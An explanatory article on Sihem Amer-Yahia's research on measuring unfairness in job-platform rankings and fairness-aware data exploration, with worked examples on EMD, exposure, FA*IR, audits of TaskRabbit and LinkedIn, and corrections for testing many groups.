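# Sihem Amer-Yahia on fair ranking and fairness-aware data exploration

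## Fairness as a data-management problem

Sihem Amer-Yahia is a computer scientist who works on databases. She is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, in Grenoble, where she moved in 2012 after posts at AT&T Labs, Yahoo! Research and the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Much of her work concerns crowdsourcing, in which an online platform gives small tasks to many people, and data exploration, in which an analyst examines a large dataset one view at a time. She lists fairness in the future of work among her research interests. With many co-authors, most often Shady Elbassuoni of the American University of Beirut, she studies how job platforms rank people and whether some groups fare worse than others.

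On a site like TaskRabbit, a customer enters a job such as home cleaning and gets a ranked list of workers. Customers look mostly at the top of these lists, so the order strongly affects who gets work.

### Scores, groups and positions

Suppose a platform scores six workers on a language test and on their approval rate (the share of past work that customers accepted). It puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranks the workers by the average.

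| Position | Worker | Gender | Language test | Approval rate | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karim | man | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Luc | man | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Nadia | woman | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Omar | man | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Julie | woman | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Sara | woman | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

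A scoring function produces the score column. Elbassuoni, Amer-Yahia and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Fairness of Ranking in Online Job Marketplaces*, write it as a weighted sum, f(w) = α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + …, where the b's are the observed attributes of worker w and the α's are weights that the user sets. Here both weights are 0.5. The function does not use gender, which is a protected attribute, meaning a trait that should not determine how the platform treats anyone.

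Group fairness requires that groups defined by protected attributes be treated alike. *Data, Responsibly*, a tutorial for database researchers by Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau (2016), defines it for yes-or-no decisions: the share of a protected group that gets the good outcome should be statistically indistinguishable from the share in the whole population. Researchers often call this demographic parity. If the good outcome is a place in the top three, one of the three women gets it, compared with three of the six workers overall. (Six people are too few for a statistical test to detect a difference, but the arithmetic is the same for six thousand.) Elbassuoni and colleagues apply the term more loosely to rankings. They call a scoring function unfair when it treats people unequally by protected attribute, and they count two groups as unequally treated when their score distributions are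 very different.

Demographic parity ignores qualifications, so the list would fail even if the three women were weaker at the job. Defenders usually argue that customers' ratings can be prejudiced, so a gap in approval rates does not justify a gap in rank. Critics usually object that some gaps reflect real differences in performance. The table does not contain enough information to determine which explanation applies here.

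Elbassuoni and colleagues measure the gap with the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the least average amount by which scores must shift to turn one group's distribution into the other's. They sort each group's scores into bins of equal width and compare the two histograms. With two groups of three, one can calculate the EMD by hand by pairing the scores in order. Karim's 0.9 goes with Nadia's 0.7, Luc's 0.8 with Julie's 0.5, and Omar's 0.6 with Sara's 0.4. The shifts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the EMD is about 0.23. The EMD is the same in both directions, so it measures how far apart two groups are but not which is worse off.

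Exposure instead measures the attention that a position in the list is assumed to receive. A common formula is 1/log₂(1 + position). First place gets 1/log₂2 = 1, third place 1/log₂4 = 0.5, and sixth place about 0.36. The men in the table have an average exposure of 0.69 and the women 0.41.

The two measures can give different results. Compressing the six scores to 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 and so on down to 0.65, in the same order, cuts the EMD to a tenth of what it was, about 0.023, but leaves exposure unchanged. A customer who sees only the order would notice no difference. An EMD near zero is therefore weak evidence of fairness when the platform shows people a ranking and hides the scores, and an exposure gap can result from score differences too small to mean anything.

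### From axioms to a search

Fairness was not a standard topic for database researchers when Julia Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau gave their tutorial at EDBT, a European database conference. They said they wanted to draw the field's attention to it, and the technical work they surveyed came mainly from data mining and algorithms. Stoyanovich and Amer-Yahia had already written together. Amer-Yahia's entry in the dblp computer-science bibliography, *Sihem Amer-Yahia*, lists their joint papers on clustering ranked data from 2009 and 2011.

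A year later, at the same conference, *Fairness and Transparency in Crowdsourcing* (Borromeo, Amer-Yahia and colleagues, 2017) proposed axioms that a fair platform must satisfy. One set covers how a platform assigns tasks, how workers complete them and how much they earn. Another covers transparency, which until then had come largely from browser plug-ins and forums where workers tracked their performance and rated the people who hired them. The paper borrows an idea from databases by proposing to write these axioms as declarative specifications. In a database query, the user states what they want and the system works out how to find it. Similarly, a platform owner would state what must hold, and software would enforce it.

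Axioms suit someone who runs a platform, but an outsider sees only ranked lists and needs a way to detect unfairness and to decide which groups to check. Amer-Yahia and her co-authors worked on both problems from 2019 on.

Amer-Yahia explained the approach at length in *Humans in Online Job Markets* (Amer-Yahia, 2020), a webinar for Simon Fraser University in November 2020. She began by saying that data science focuses on data and insights, whereas people care about how others treat them, how well they are doing, how they feel and what they learn. Fairness was the first of these four concerns. For any job site, she assigns a discrimination value to every combination of group, job query and location. To compute it, she compares the group with its "variants", the groups that differ from it in just one attribute. For Black women, these are Black men, Asian women and white women. In her example,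 Black women in the San Francisco ranking for home cleaning are at EMDs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 from the comparison groups, and the discrimination value is the mean, about 0.38.

This scheme can use measures other than EMD. Google's job search ranks jobs for people rather than people for jobs, so it has no worker scores to compare. Amer-Yahia instead used the Jaccard index, which measures how much two sets of results overlap.

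Once the values are in a table, questions about fairness become queries over it. Amer-Yahia's examples include finding the two groups for which TaskRabbit is most unfair, the five jobs with the least discrimination against Asian men across all locations, and the best place among New York, Boston and Washington for a woman to look for event-staffing work. The table can be large. Two genders and three ethnicities make eleven groups, counting "women" and "Asians" as well as "Asian women", and her TaskRabbit data had 5,361 combinations of job and place, which gives nearly 59,000 values. *Fairness in Online Jobs* (Amer-Yahia, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2020) therefore adapts top-k algorithms, a standard database tool for finding the highest or lowest entries without reading everything.

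Amer-Yahia makes fairness a data-management problem by searching for the groups that a system treats unfairly. An ordinary audit instead tests an existing suspicion, for instance that a site ranks women low. Elbassuoni and colleagues illustrate why the search is needed with a scoring function that might treat men and women equally and still be unfair to older Asian Americans compared with younger white Americans, which checking gender alone would not reveal.

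Amer-Yahia wants workers, the "requesters" who hire them, and platform designers all to have such tools. What any of them should do with a finding is another matter. Elbassuoni and colleagues leave the next step to the user, and in the webinar Amer-Yahia listed both explaining discrimination and repairing it as open questions. The first is the harder gap to live with. A value of 0.38 for Black women in San Francisco is compatible with prejudiced ratings, with badly chosen weights, or with a difference in experience, and each would call for a different remedy. (On repair she pointed to work by others at the time, and has since written several papers herself.)

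A webinar slide marked "EDBT 2016" defines disparate treatment as treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact as the result of doing so systematically. Lawyers generally use "disparate impact" more widely, for neutral-looking rules that happen to hurt one group. The wider sense fits Amer-Yahia's model better, since a scoring function that uses only test results and approval rates cannot treat anyone differently because of gender. Any gap between the groups must come in through the observed attributes.

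### Talks and tutorials

Amer-Yahia has presented this work to many audiences. *Keynotes and Talks* (2014), a list she has kept up on her website since that year, includes "Fairness in Online Labor Markets" three times in 2019 and "Fairness on Online Labor Markets" three times in 2022. In May 2022 she also spoke on algorithmic discrimination at a public library in Grenoble. Her home page lists two French press pieces from December 2019 under the title "Le testing algorithmique". In French, *testing* means sending an employer or landlord applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, to check for discrimination.

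In autumn 2019, Amer-Yahia, Senjuti Basu Roy of the New Jersey Institute of Technology and others also organised a three-day NII Shonan Meeting in Japan on people, AI and the future of work (FoW). The meeting led to a blog post for SIGMOD, the database researchers' association, titled "Imagine All the People and AI in the FoW", which is most likely the SIGMOD post her home page dates to 23 September 2019. It also led to a 2020 article, *Making AI Machines Work for Humans in FoW*, by some thirty authors including Amer-Yahia and Basu Roy. In the webinar, Amer-Yahia drew on the article to criticise online labour markets for tending to treat people as low-level agents who serve the goals of AI. Fairness is one part of this larger programme, along with skills, motivation and safety.

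The same holds for her teaching. *Tutorials* (2014), another list on her website that she has since updated, has thirteen entries. Seven are on XML, a document format she worked on early in her career, and none is on fairness alone. The closest is *The Ever Evolving Online Labor Market* (Amer-Yahia and Basu Roy, 2019), a 90-minute tutorial at the 2019 VLDB conference that covered hiring, team formation, learning and much else. A ten-minute slot on impact included fairness along with several other subjects, and fairness came up again near the end as one of several goals a platform might optimise.

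Amer-Yahia and Basu Roy moderated a panel at SIGMOD 2021. In *Data Management to Social Science and Back in the Future of Work*, Amer-Yahia and Basu Roy (2021) set the panellists four questions, the last of them about fairness to everyone with a stake in a platform. That question covered workers' right to unite and demand paid vacation, protection of platforms from abuse, and audits to detect discrimination in who gets jobs and exposure. dblp lists Amer-Yahia as one of nearly a hundred co-authors on a joint summary of the 2023 Web Conference tutorials, but her own list has no entry for it, and co-authoring the summary is not evidence that she taught fair ranking there.

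Evaggelia Pitoura and Kostas Stefanidis presented DARE Lab's tutorial *Fairness in Rankings and Recommenders* at EDBT in 2020. They sorted fairness definitions for ranked outputs into those based on attention, probability and pairwise comparisons. The earth mover's distance (EMD) between score distributions does not fit neatly into any of these groups, because it compares scores before they are ranked.

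### Three other ways to define a fair ranking

In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2017), Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich compare a protected group's share of the top ten, the top twenty and so on with its share of the whole list, giving more weight to gaps near the top. Women make up half of the six-worker list but none of its top two and a quarter of its top four, so the gaps at those cutoffs are 0.5 and 0.25. Unlike EMD, this method needs no scores, but the analyst must name the protected group first.

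FA*IR, a method that Meike Zehlike and colleagues published in 2017, guarantees the protected group a minimum number of places in every prefix of the list. The user sets a target share and a significance level. The method then calculates the smallest number of protected candidates that could plausibly appear by chance if the probability of a protected candidate taking each place equalled the target share. With a target of one half and a level of 0.1, there must be at least one woman among the first four and two among the first seven. (Zehlike and colleagues also correct for testing many prefixes, which loosens the requirement further.) Nadia is third, so the six-worker list passes, even though the women's average exposure is 40 per cent below the men's. Unlike a measure of unfairness alone, the method returns a new ranking, but it requires someone to make the non-technical choices of protected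 group and target share.

Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims, in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), treat attention as a good to be distributed. One of their constraints gives groups equal average exposure, and another gives exposure in proportion to merit, or utility. For each worker and position, they compute the probability that the worker should appear there, making the ranking as useful as possible within the constraint. The site then draws an order from these probabilities. If the scores in the table are taken as merit, the women's average exposure would have to rise from 0.41 to 0.45 to be proportional. Equal exposure would require 0.55. The proportional constraint would therefore leave most of the gap in place, so the choice between the two depends on whether one trusts the scores.

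The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that many definitions of fair ranking allocate exposure by worthiness, but that the literature has done little to define worthiness. Amer-Yahia's EMD measure avoids this problem because it does not require an estimate of true merit, but it also cannot distinguish a prejudiced score from an accurate one. She takes the scoring function as given, assumes that someone has recorded or guessed each worker's gender and ethnicity, and uses equal score distributions as the standard of fairness. She searches for the groups instead of fixing them in advance, and anyone who compares enough small groups will find some whose score distributions differ widely by chance.

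## Measuring unfairness in job rankings

Comparing groups first requires deciding how to divide people up. The six workers in the example table could be divided in only one way because gender was their only protected attribute. A real platform may record or guess gender, ethnicity, age, country and language, and the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of attribute values.

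### The most unfair partitioning

Elbassuoni and colleagues turn the choice into an optimisation problem. A partitioning divides all the workers into groups that do not overlap and leave nobody out. For each partitioning they build one histogram of scores per group, calculate the EMD between every pair of groups, and take the plain average:

unfairness(P, f) = average over all pairs i, j of EMD(h(pᵢ, f), h(pⱼ, f))

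Here P is the partitioning, f is the scoring function, and h(pᵢ, f) is the histogram of scores in group pᵢ. The most unfair partitioning has the highest average. It doesn't have to divide everyone by the same attributes. In a toy example with ten workers, it keeps the women together and splits the men by language into three groups. The average ignores group size, so a group of one counts as much as a group of a thousand.

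A program that checked every partitioning had not finished after two days, with six attributes of at most five values each. Elbassuoni and colleagues therefore wrote two heuristics, which are faster but may miss the best answer. The first, "balanced", has three steps:

1. Split all the workers by each protected attribute in turn, and keep the split with the highest average EMD.
2. Try splitting every current group by each remaining attribute, and pick the attribute with the highest new average.
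3. If the new average is higher than the old one, keep the finer groups and return to step 2. Otherwise discard the last split and stop.

Suppose a function gives men scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and women scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Splitting by gender gives an EMD of 0.8. Splitting both groups again by an irrelevant trait with two values, such as being left- or right-handed, gives four groups and therefore six pairs. Four of the pairs compare men with women and have an EMD of 0.8 each. The other two compare people of the same gender and have an EMD of about 0. The average drops to 3.2/6, or about 0.53, so the search stops at gender.

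The second heuristic, "unbalanced", tests each group separately. It splits a group if the resulting subgroups would have a higher average EMD from the group's siblings (the other groups from the same split) than the group itself has. It then repeats the test on each subgroup, whose siblings are now only the other subgroups.

The method can fail badly on the same example. If a split of the men gives subgroups that are 0.801 from the women on average, the method accepts it. From then on it compares men only with other men, whose scores differ only by chance, and it may go on splitting until there are dozens of nearly identical male groups. With the women in one group and the men in 40, fewer than one in twenty pairs of groups would compare women with men, and the average distance across all pairs would be about 0.04.

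Elbassuoni and colleagues got almost exactly that figure. They simulated a crowdsourcing site with 500 workers and then with 7,300, the estimated number of people active on Amazon Mechanical Turk at any time. Each worker had six protected attributes (gender, country, year of birth, language, ethnicity and years of experience) and two observed ones, a language test and an approval rate. With 7,300 workers and a function biased by gender in the way just described, balanced scored 0.800 and unbalanced 0.040. They attribute the difference to the local stopping rule, and add that unbalanced did as well as balanced in some other runs.

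Balanced also correctly split workers by gender and country in a harder case, in which American men scored high and American women low, the reverse held for workers from "other" countries, and Indians of both genders scored in the middle. But it was slower, taking about 1.6 hours with 7,300 workers, while unbalanced took around 20 minutes on the random functions.

A greedy search of this kind can still miss bias that appears only in combinations of attributes, which was the reason for searching. For example, a function might favour young women and older men, and mark down older women and young men by the same amount. Neither gender nor age would show a gap alone, so balanced may begin with whichever attribute looks worst by chance and stop before it combines gender and age.

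### What random scores look like

The simulation also included five functions with no bias built in. Elbassuoni and colleagues filled in every attribute at random and ranked workers by the language test alone, the approval rate alone, or one of three mixtures of the two. With 500 workers, the average EMD was still between 0.177 and 0.257. The two single-attribute functions had the highest values, and the researchers conclude that using fewer observed attributes raises the chance of unfairness.

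A simpler explanation is that the groups are very small. Gender, country, language and ethnicity alone make 72 combinations. Grouping birth year and experience into five bands each would raise that to 1,800 combinations for 500 workers, so most groups would contain one person. The EMD between two one-person groups is the difference between their scores. Test results and approval rates ran from 25 to 100, or 0.25 to 1 after dividing by 100, and two numbers drawn uniformly at random from that range differ by 0.25 on average. Averaging two attributes pulls scores towards the middle, which makes the typical difference smaller.

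| Weights on the two attributes | Expected difference between two random workers | Average EMD, 500 workers | Average EMD, 7,300 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.243–0.257 | 0.208–0.211 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.191–0.196 | 0.161–0.163 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.177–0.179 | 0.122–0.151 |

(The last row assumes that the mixture with the lowest values is the one with equal weights. The other two mixtures mirror each other and should score alike, as they do.)

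Chance variation in near-empty groups would produce values within about 0.01 of the results for 500 workers. The values fall when the pool grows to 7,300, as expected from noise when each group has more people. So an average EMD of 0.2 on a real platform could mean substantial unfairness or none at all. The measure can detect gross bias, since 0.8 is far above anything in the table, but it needs a baseline. One could get a baseline by repeatedly shuffling the scores among the workers and rerunning the search to see how high the average goes by chance.

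FA\*IR has such a baseline built in, because it derives its minimum numbers from a series of coin tosses with fixed odds. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) instead uses draws from the actual pool, so the odds change as people leave it. If three of ten applicants are in the protected group and the first two drawn are both protected, the chance that the next is protected is one in eight, whereas the coin-toss model would still give three in ten. The two models diverge once the shortlist is more than about a tenth of the pool.

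The six-worker list has no woman in its top two. Coin tosses would produce that result a quarter of the time and draws from the pool a fifth of the time, so the list would pass both tests at any usual threshold. But both tests check one group at a time. Testing eleven groups at the 10 per cent level would flag about one even on a perfectly fair site, so anyone searching over groups has to correct for the number tested.

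*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) also searches every combination of protected attributes, but it compares two populations, such as the people a model accepts and those it rejects, and finds the subgroup whose share differs most between them. A one-person group can barely affect the result, but the drawback is that a small minority can barely affect it either. If Asian women make up 4 per cent of the rejected and none of the accepted, the gap is 0.04, which is smaller than the 0.05 gap produced if women in general make up 53 per cent of one population and 48 per cent of the other.

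### TaskRabbit and Google

Elbassuoni, Amer-Yahia and Ghizzawi extended the search in a 2020 journal article, *Fairness of Scoring in Online Job Marketplaces*. In a webinar that year, Amer-Yahia described applying it to TaskRabbit data on 2,182 workers, covering the 20 most popular services in 45 American cities. In 89 of the 287 queries, apparently those where gender gave the most unfair split, men filled 83 per cent of the top 50 places. That figure alone doesn't show that the rankings were unfair to women, because most of the workers may have been men. In a later TaskRabbit dataset, 75 per cent were. Selecting the queries with the worst gender gap would also push the figure up.

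The later dataset comes from *Fairness in Online Jobs*, which measures unfairness across a whole site rather than in one ranking at a time. Amer-Yahia and her co-authors crawled every job on offer in 56 cities between June and August 2019, and collected data on 3,311 workers. For each group, query and location, they computed the discrimination value described earlier, the average distance from groups that differ in one attribute. They call questions like those in the webinar, such as which two groups fare worst, "quantification". In "comparison", they look for exceptions, such as cities where the difference in treatment between men and women departs from the overall pattern.

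The top-k algorithms that the paper adapts come from the computer scientist Ronald Fagin. In the best-known version, each ranking has its own list of groups, sorted from most to least unfairly treated. Suppose there are two lists and the task is to find the group with the highest average:

| Row | Home cleaning | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asian women 0.40 | Black women 0.36 |
| 2 | Black women 0.38 | Black men 0.20 |
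| 3 | Black men 0.22 | Asian women 0.10 |

The algorithm reads the first row and looks up the missing value for each group in it. Asian women average 0.25 and Black women 0.37. A group further down can average at most (0.40 + 0.36)/2 = 0.38, the average of the row's two values. This is still above 0.37, so the algorithm reads the next row. The second row adds Black men, who average 0.21, and lowers the highest possible average for the groups below to 0.29. Black women are now certain to have the highest average, so the algorithm can stop, however many rows remain.

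The Google study ran over the same three months and drew its searches from the top and bottom ten TaskRabbit query-location pairs, with help from Google's Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms. In Amer-Yahia's example, comparing Black women's results with Asian women's gives Jaccard values of 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.65. These must be distances, the share of results that two lists do not have in common, if a high value is to signal unfairness. They are harder to interpret than a gap in rank, because two women could get completely different lists of equally good jobs and the distance would still be at its maximum.

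Small groups are again a problem in the TaskRabbit data. El Rabaa, Elbassuoni and colleagues (2023) reuse the data in *A Framework to Maximize Group Fairness for Workers on Online Labor Platforms* and report that 69 per cent of workers were white, 24 per cent Black and 7 per cent Asian. Asian women were 2 per cent, or about 66 people across 56 cities. A typical city would have one, and her position in a single ranking could decide the value for "Asian women" in that city.

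El Rabaa and colleagues also created eight artificial platforms by resampling the TaskRabbit workers to change the mix of genders or ethnicities. One of these was 70 per cent male, compared with 75 per cent for the real TaskRabbit. They then picked 20 jobs at random and found the five fairest combinations of job and platform for each of six groups, such as Black women or white men. The 70 per cent platform appeared in all six top fives and the real TaskRabbit in none. They point out that individual jobs can differ even when the totals are similar. Packing for a move in Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, was 83 per cent male on TaskRabbit and 75 per cent male on the artificial platform. Still, both platforms drew on the same workers and had nearly the same gender mix. It looks as if swapping a few people can change a site's fairness a great deal, which makes a ranking of the "most unfair"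 cities or jobs hard to trust without error bars.

### Audits of similar sites

*Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) audited TaskRabbit and Fiverr, a site for online jobs such as logo design, using about 13,500 profiles collected in late 2015, four years before the 2019 crawl. On TaskRabbit, the researchers searched every task category in the ten largest cities it served, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They used regression to compare workers with similar experience, controlling for factors such as time on the site and number of completed tasks.

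On both sites, workers perceived as Black got worse ratings than similarly qualified workers perceived as white. On TaskRabbit, perceived race and gender also correlated with search position, though the disadvantaged group varied by city. BloombergQuint's *Studies Show Racial and Gender Discrimination Throughout the Gig Economy* reported that, overall, white women and Black men ranked lower, while Asian workers and Black women ranked higher. These results are good evidence for Amer-Yahia's approach. Anyone who checked race and gender separately could have concluded that Black women were doubly disadvantaged, and her comparison questions are meant to find such differences between cities.

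The two teams disagree in effect about what counts as unfair. Amer-Yahia's earlier TaskRabbit analysis left out reviews, badges and hourly rates, so a group that ranked low because its members had less experience would show up as unfairly treated. Hannák and colleagues adjust for experience and would not count that gap. But adjusting can hide unfairness. Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces* reports that Christo Wilson, a member of Hannák's team, suspected that TaskRabbit's algorithm took customer feedback into account. If prejudiced customers give Black workers worse ratings and the site ranks by ratings, comparing only workers with equal ratings hides the harm. The raw gap better measures what happens to a group, while the adjusted gap comes closer to showing what the algorithm itself adds. Neither identifies the cause, and Hannák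 and colleagues say explicitly that their data cannot.

El Rabaa and colleagues describe an audit of the résumé-search sites Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder that measured both the overall difference in rank between men and women and the difference between men and women with the same qualifications. It found gaps of both kinds on all three sites. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, go further and try to separate the algorithm's own bias from bias that comes from users or from society at large. Their test, which they applied to two LinkedIn algorithms, checks whether equally qualified candidates get equal opportunity.

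Outsiders have less data to work with. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026), Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the tool recruiters use to find candidates, without LinkedIn's knowledge. They collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 queries, through a cheaper subscription that shows only part of the network. LinkedIn had said in 2019 that it reorders results so that each gender's share of the top results, however many are counted, matches its share of all the candidates found for that search, within rounding. The audit nevertheless found minority groups under-represented in the early ranks for many queries. Rounding could explain some of this, because a group with 10 per cent of the candidates can be absent from the top nine without breaking the rule. Behzad and colleagues accept that some early gaps may be impossible to remove.

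They also repeated many searches on five days and found that some groups' positions changed more than others'. A recruiter who repeats a search the next day may no longer find the same person, and a measure based on one day's results does not capture this.

### Guessing gender and ethnicity

The researchers behind these outside audits had no access to workers' own accounts of their gender or ethnicity. Amer-Yahia's team assigned both from profile pictures, and Hannák and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk to do the same. Photographs are better suited to studying customers, who also judge by the picture, than to studying algorithms, since nothing suggests that TaskRabbit's ranking uses faces. Behzad and colleagues inferred gender mainly from first names, using American Social Security records, and the results matched their own manual labels in 95 per cent of 5,700 cases.

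Random labelling errors make a biased site look fairer. In the earlier example, where men score above 0.8 and women below 0.2, mislabelling a tenth of each group lowers the EMD from 0.8 to 0.64 if the groups are the same size. Errors distort the results more for small groups. If labellers mistook just 1 per cent of the other TaskRabbit workers for Asian women, about a third of the people labelled as Asian women would be mislabelled.

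Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, show how a reasonably accurate classifier can mislead an audit. In their example a search returns 100 candidates, of whom 30 belong to a minority, but the classifier counts 40. The minority then appears to get more visibility than it does. The simplest remedy they discuss corrects the count with the classifier's known error rates:

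true share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the classifier recognises 26 of the 30 minority candidates and wrongly adds 14 of the other 70, the rates are 0.87 and 0.20, and the formula recovers the true share of 0.30. The formula works only if the error rates are the same in the search results as in the data used to estimate them. That is doubtful, because most people in the search results fit the query, while most people in the labelled data do not. Jaenich and colleagues designed a method for this mismatch. It performed better than earlier methods on a standard test collection of documents, but they did not test it on job candidates.

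The correction estimates how many people in a list belong to a group without identifying them, which is enough for measures based on a group's share of the top places. Computing Amer-Yahia's EMD requires knowing whose score goes in which histogram, so one would have to correct the count in every bin separately. With 66 Asian women in 56 cities, most of those bins would be empty.

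## Fairness in interactive data exploration

Interactive data exploration shows people one view of a large dataset, lets them react, and then shows or suggests the next. In a 2017 keynote, Amer-Yahia explained that analysts can often express only part of what they need and often have to see results before they can go further. She also recommended looking at labelled groups, such as middle-aged women in California, because data on single individuals is sparse and noisy.

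An analyst can explore data to find unfairness, for instance by trying several scoring functions on the same workers. The exploration can also be unfair itself, if the system keeps showing some groups and leaves others out. Two of Amer-Yahia's projects in this area explicitly aim at fairness. FaiRank is a tool for examining job rankings, and R-Fairness is a set of measures for review sites. Her work on rating summaries and on testing many groups aims at useful and reliable findings, but it is also relevant to fairness because it determines which groups an analyst sees.

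### FaiRank

*FaiRank* (Ghizzawi, Marinescu and colleagues, 2019), demonstrated at EDBT, turned the search for an unfair partitioning into an interactive tool. The user enters a scoring function and a set of people with their attributes, some of which are protected. FaiRank finds a partitioning of the people on the protected attributes and reports how unfair the function is across it. The user can then change the function and see how the result changes.

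The tool has three kinds of user. An auditor monitors a marketplace. A job owner compares versions of a scoring function before using one to rank candidates. An end-user, such as a worker looking for a site to join, compares the fairness of jobs across marketplaces.

A job owner might vary the scoring weights for the six workers from the first section. With equal weights on the language test and the approval rate, the EMD between men and women is 0.23. With all the weight on the language test, it falls to 0.10, and the women move from third, fifth and sixth place to second, fourth and sixth. With all the weight on the approval rate, it rises to 0.37. The job owner learns that most of the gap comes from the approval rate, which a single audit figure would not reveal. Whether to drop the approval rate still depends on whether customers' judgements are prejudiced, and FaiRank has no data on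 that.

Making it this easy to try functions also creates a risk of choosing one whose low EMD is partly due to luck, especially with few candidates. A job owner who tries twenty functions and keeps the one with the lowest EMD may well see a larger gap in the next group of applicants.

Ghizzawi and colleagues also cover platforms that disclose less, by anonymising some attributes or publishing only the ranking. Anonymising can hide a group completely. If a site reports age only as "under 40" or "40 and over", good results for people in their forties can mask bad ones for people in their sixties. When only the ranking is available, position is the simplest substitute for a score. By that measure, the women in the original list are 2.3 places below the men on average, but it treats a drop from first to second place the same as a drop from fifth to sixth, although dropping from first reduces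 exposure far more.

Later tools analyze a bare ranking somewhat differently. For cases where the auditor cannot query the ranking system, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, test whether protected attributes, rather than task-relevant features, drive the order. This is closer to the adjusted comparisons of Hannák and colleagues than to FaiRank's raw gap. Complexity Science Hub's *Ranks of Disparity*, an interactive website built on hyperFA\*IR, lets users upload a ranking, assess it and explore possible improvements.

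### Choosing which summaries to show

Amer-Yahia's work on ratings serves a different user, an analyst who wants to know who likes what. *Exploring Ratings in Subjective Databases* (Amer-Yahia, Milo and Youngmann, 2021) presents a system for exploring items, people and people's opinions of the items together. At each step, the system shows the analyst "rating maps" that summarise trends in the ratings, choosing maps that are both useful and different from one another. The same researchers demonstrated the system as *SubDEx* in 2021, with conference participants acting as the analysts.

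There are too many possible maps to compute them all, so the system discards weak candidates early, using confidence intervals and multi-armed bandits. With confidence intervals, a system usually estimates a range for each map's usefulness from part of the data. If it needs three maps and already has three whose ranges start at 0.6 or higher, it can drop any map whose range ends at 0.5 or lower without reading the rest of the data. Bandit methods decide which candidates to examine further and devote most of the computation to promising ones.

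A set of maps can be varied without being fair to the people in them. For example, an analyst could study one map by age, one by city and one by cuisine without learning that older women rate a restaurant differently from everyone else. The two stated goals, usefulness and diversity, do not require the system to show every group, or to show groups in proportion to their size.

A later experiment raises a concern about the usefulness score too. In *Guided Exploration of Data Summaries* (2022), Youngmann, Amer-Yahia and Personnaz scored summaries on uniformity (how alike the members of each group are), diversity and novelty. Methods that weighted uniformity heavily reached the highest total score. But the groups that the analyst was supposed to find were not necessarily the most uniform, and finding them seemed to depend on a mix of diversity and novelty, or on very high diversity. The study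 does not address fairness, but a score like this could rank a mixed group such as "women over 50" below a more uniform one, regardless of its members' experience.

### Testing many groups

Anyone who tests many groups has to correct for the number of tests, as the eleven-group example in the last section showed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so with a thousand tests the usual level of 0.05 becomes 0.00005. This makes even one false finding unlikely. Methods that control the false discovery rate are less strict, limiting only the expected share of false findings among those reported.

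Both approaches are awkward in interactive work because nobody knows beforehand how many tests the analyst will run. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), by Zheguang Zhao and colleagues, uses α-investing, which gives the analyst a budget called wealth. In a simple version, wealth starts at 0.05. A test at the 0.01 level reduces it by about 0.0101 if the result is not significant and adds 0.05 if it is. Four nonsignificant results at the start leave 0.0096, too little for a fifth test at the same level. The order of tests therefore matters, since an analyst who starts with small groups, where real differences are hard to detect, may run out of wealth before reaching the large ones. Zhao and colleagues list recovering from that situation as future work.

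Significance alone can also give a very narrow picture. *SHEVA* (de Almeida, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later tool from Amer-Yahia's group, gives the example of an analyst who asks about male users and gets back only 25-to-30-year-old engineers in California. To avoid this, Bouarour, Benouaret and Amer-Yahia look for a fixed number of groups that pass a test and together cover as much of the data as possible in *Significance and Coverage in Group Testing on the Social Web* (2022). They prove that the problem is computationally hard and offer two algorithms, a greedy one with a guarantee on how close it comes to the best answer and a faster one based on α-investing. Their *Optimizing Data Coverage and Significance in Multiple Hypothesis Testing on User Groups* adds the reverse problem of getting the best significance while covering at least a set amount of the data.

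*A Framework for Statistically-Sound Customer Segment Search* (Amer-Yahia, Berti-Equille and Chibah, 2021) compares shop customers' purchases before and after a promotion. Of 16,058 candidate comparisons, 4,122 passed the Bonferroni correction and 4,313 passed a method meant to control the false discovery rate. Scanning the candidates from largest coverage to smallest returned 26, few enough for an analyst to read, and the researchers report that these covered the data at least as well.

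But scanning by coverage can lose findings. The same study compared men's and women's purchases by location, using two ways of dividing the customers. The usual scan, which starts with the smallest p-values, returned 16 results both times, while the coverage scan returned 8 in one case and none in the other.

Testing of this kind would remove most false alarms caused by noise in the job rankings. Suppose a city has 50 workers for some job and the only Asian woman among them comes last. Chance alone would put her there one time in 50. With eleven groups to test, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, so her position could not count as significant unless the list had at least 220 workers. If the correction covered all 59,000 or so values in Amer-Yahia's earlier TaskRabbit table, the list would need more than a million workers, hundreds of times as many as the 2019 crawl found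 in all 56 cities.

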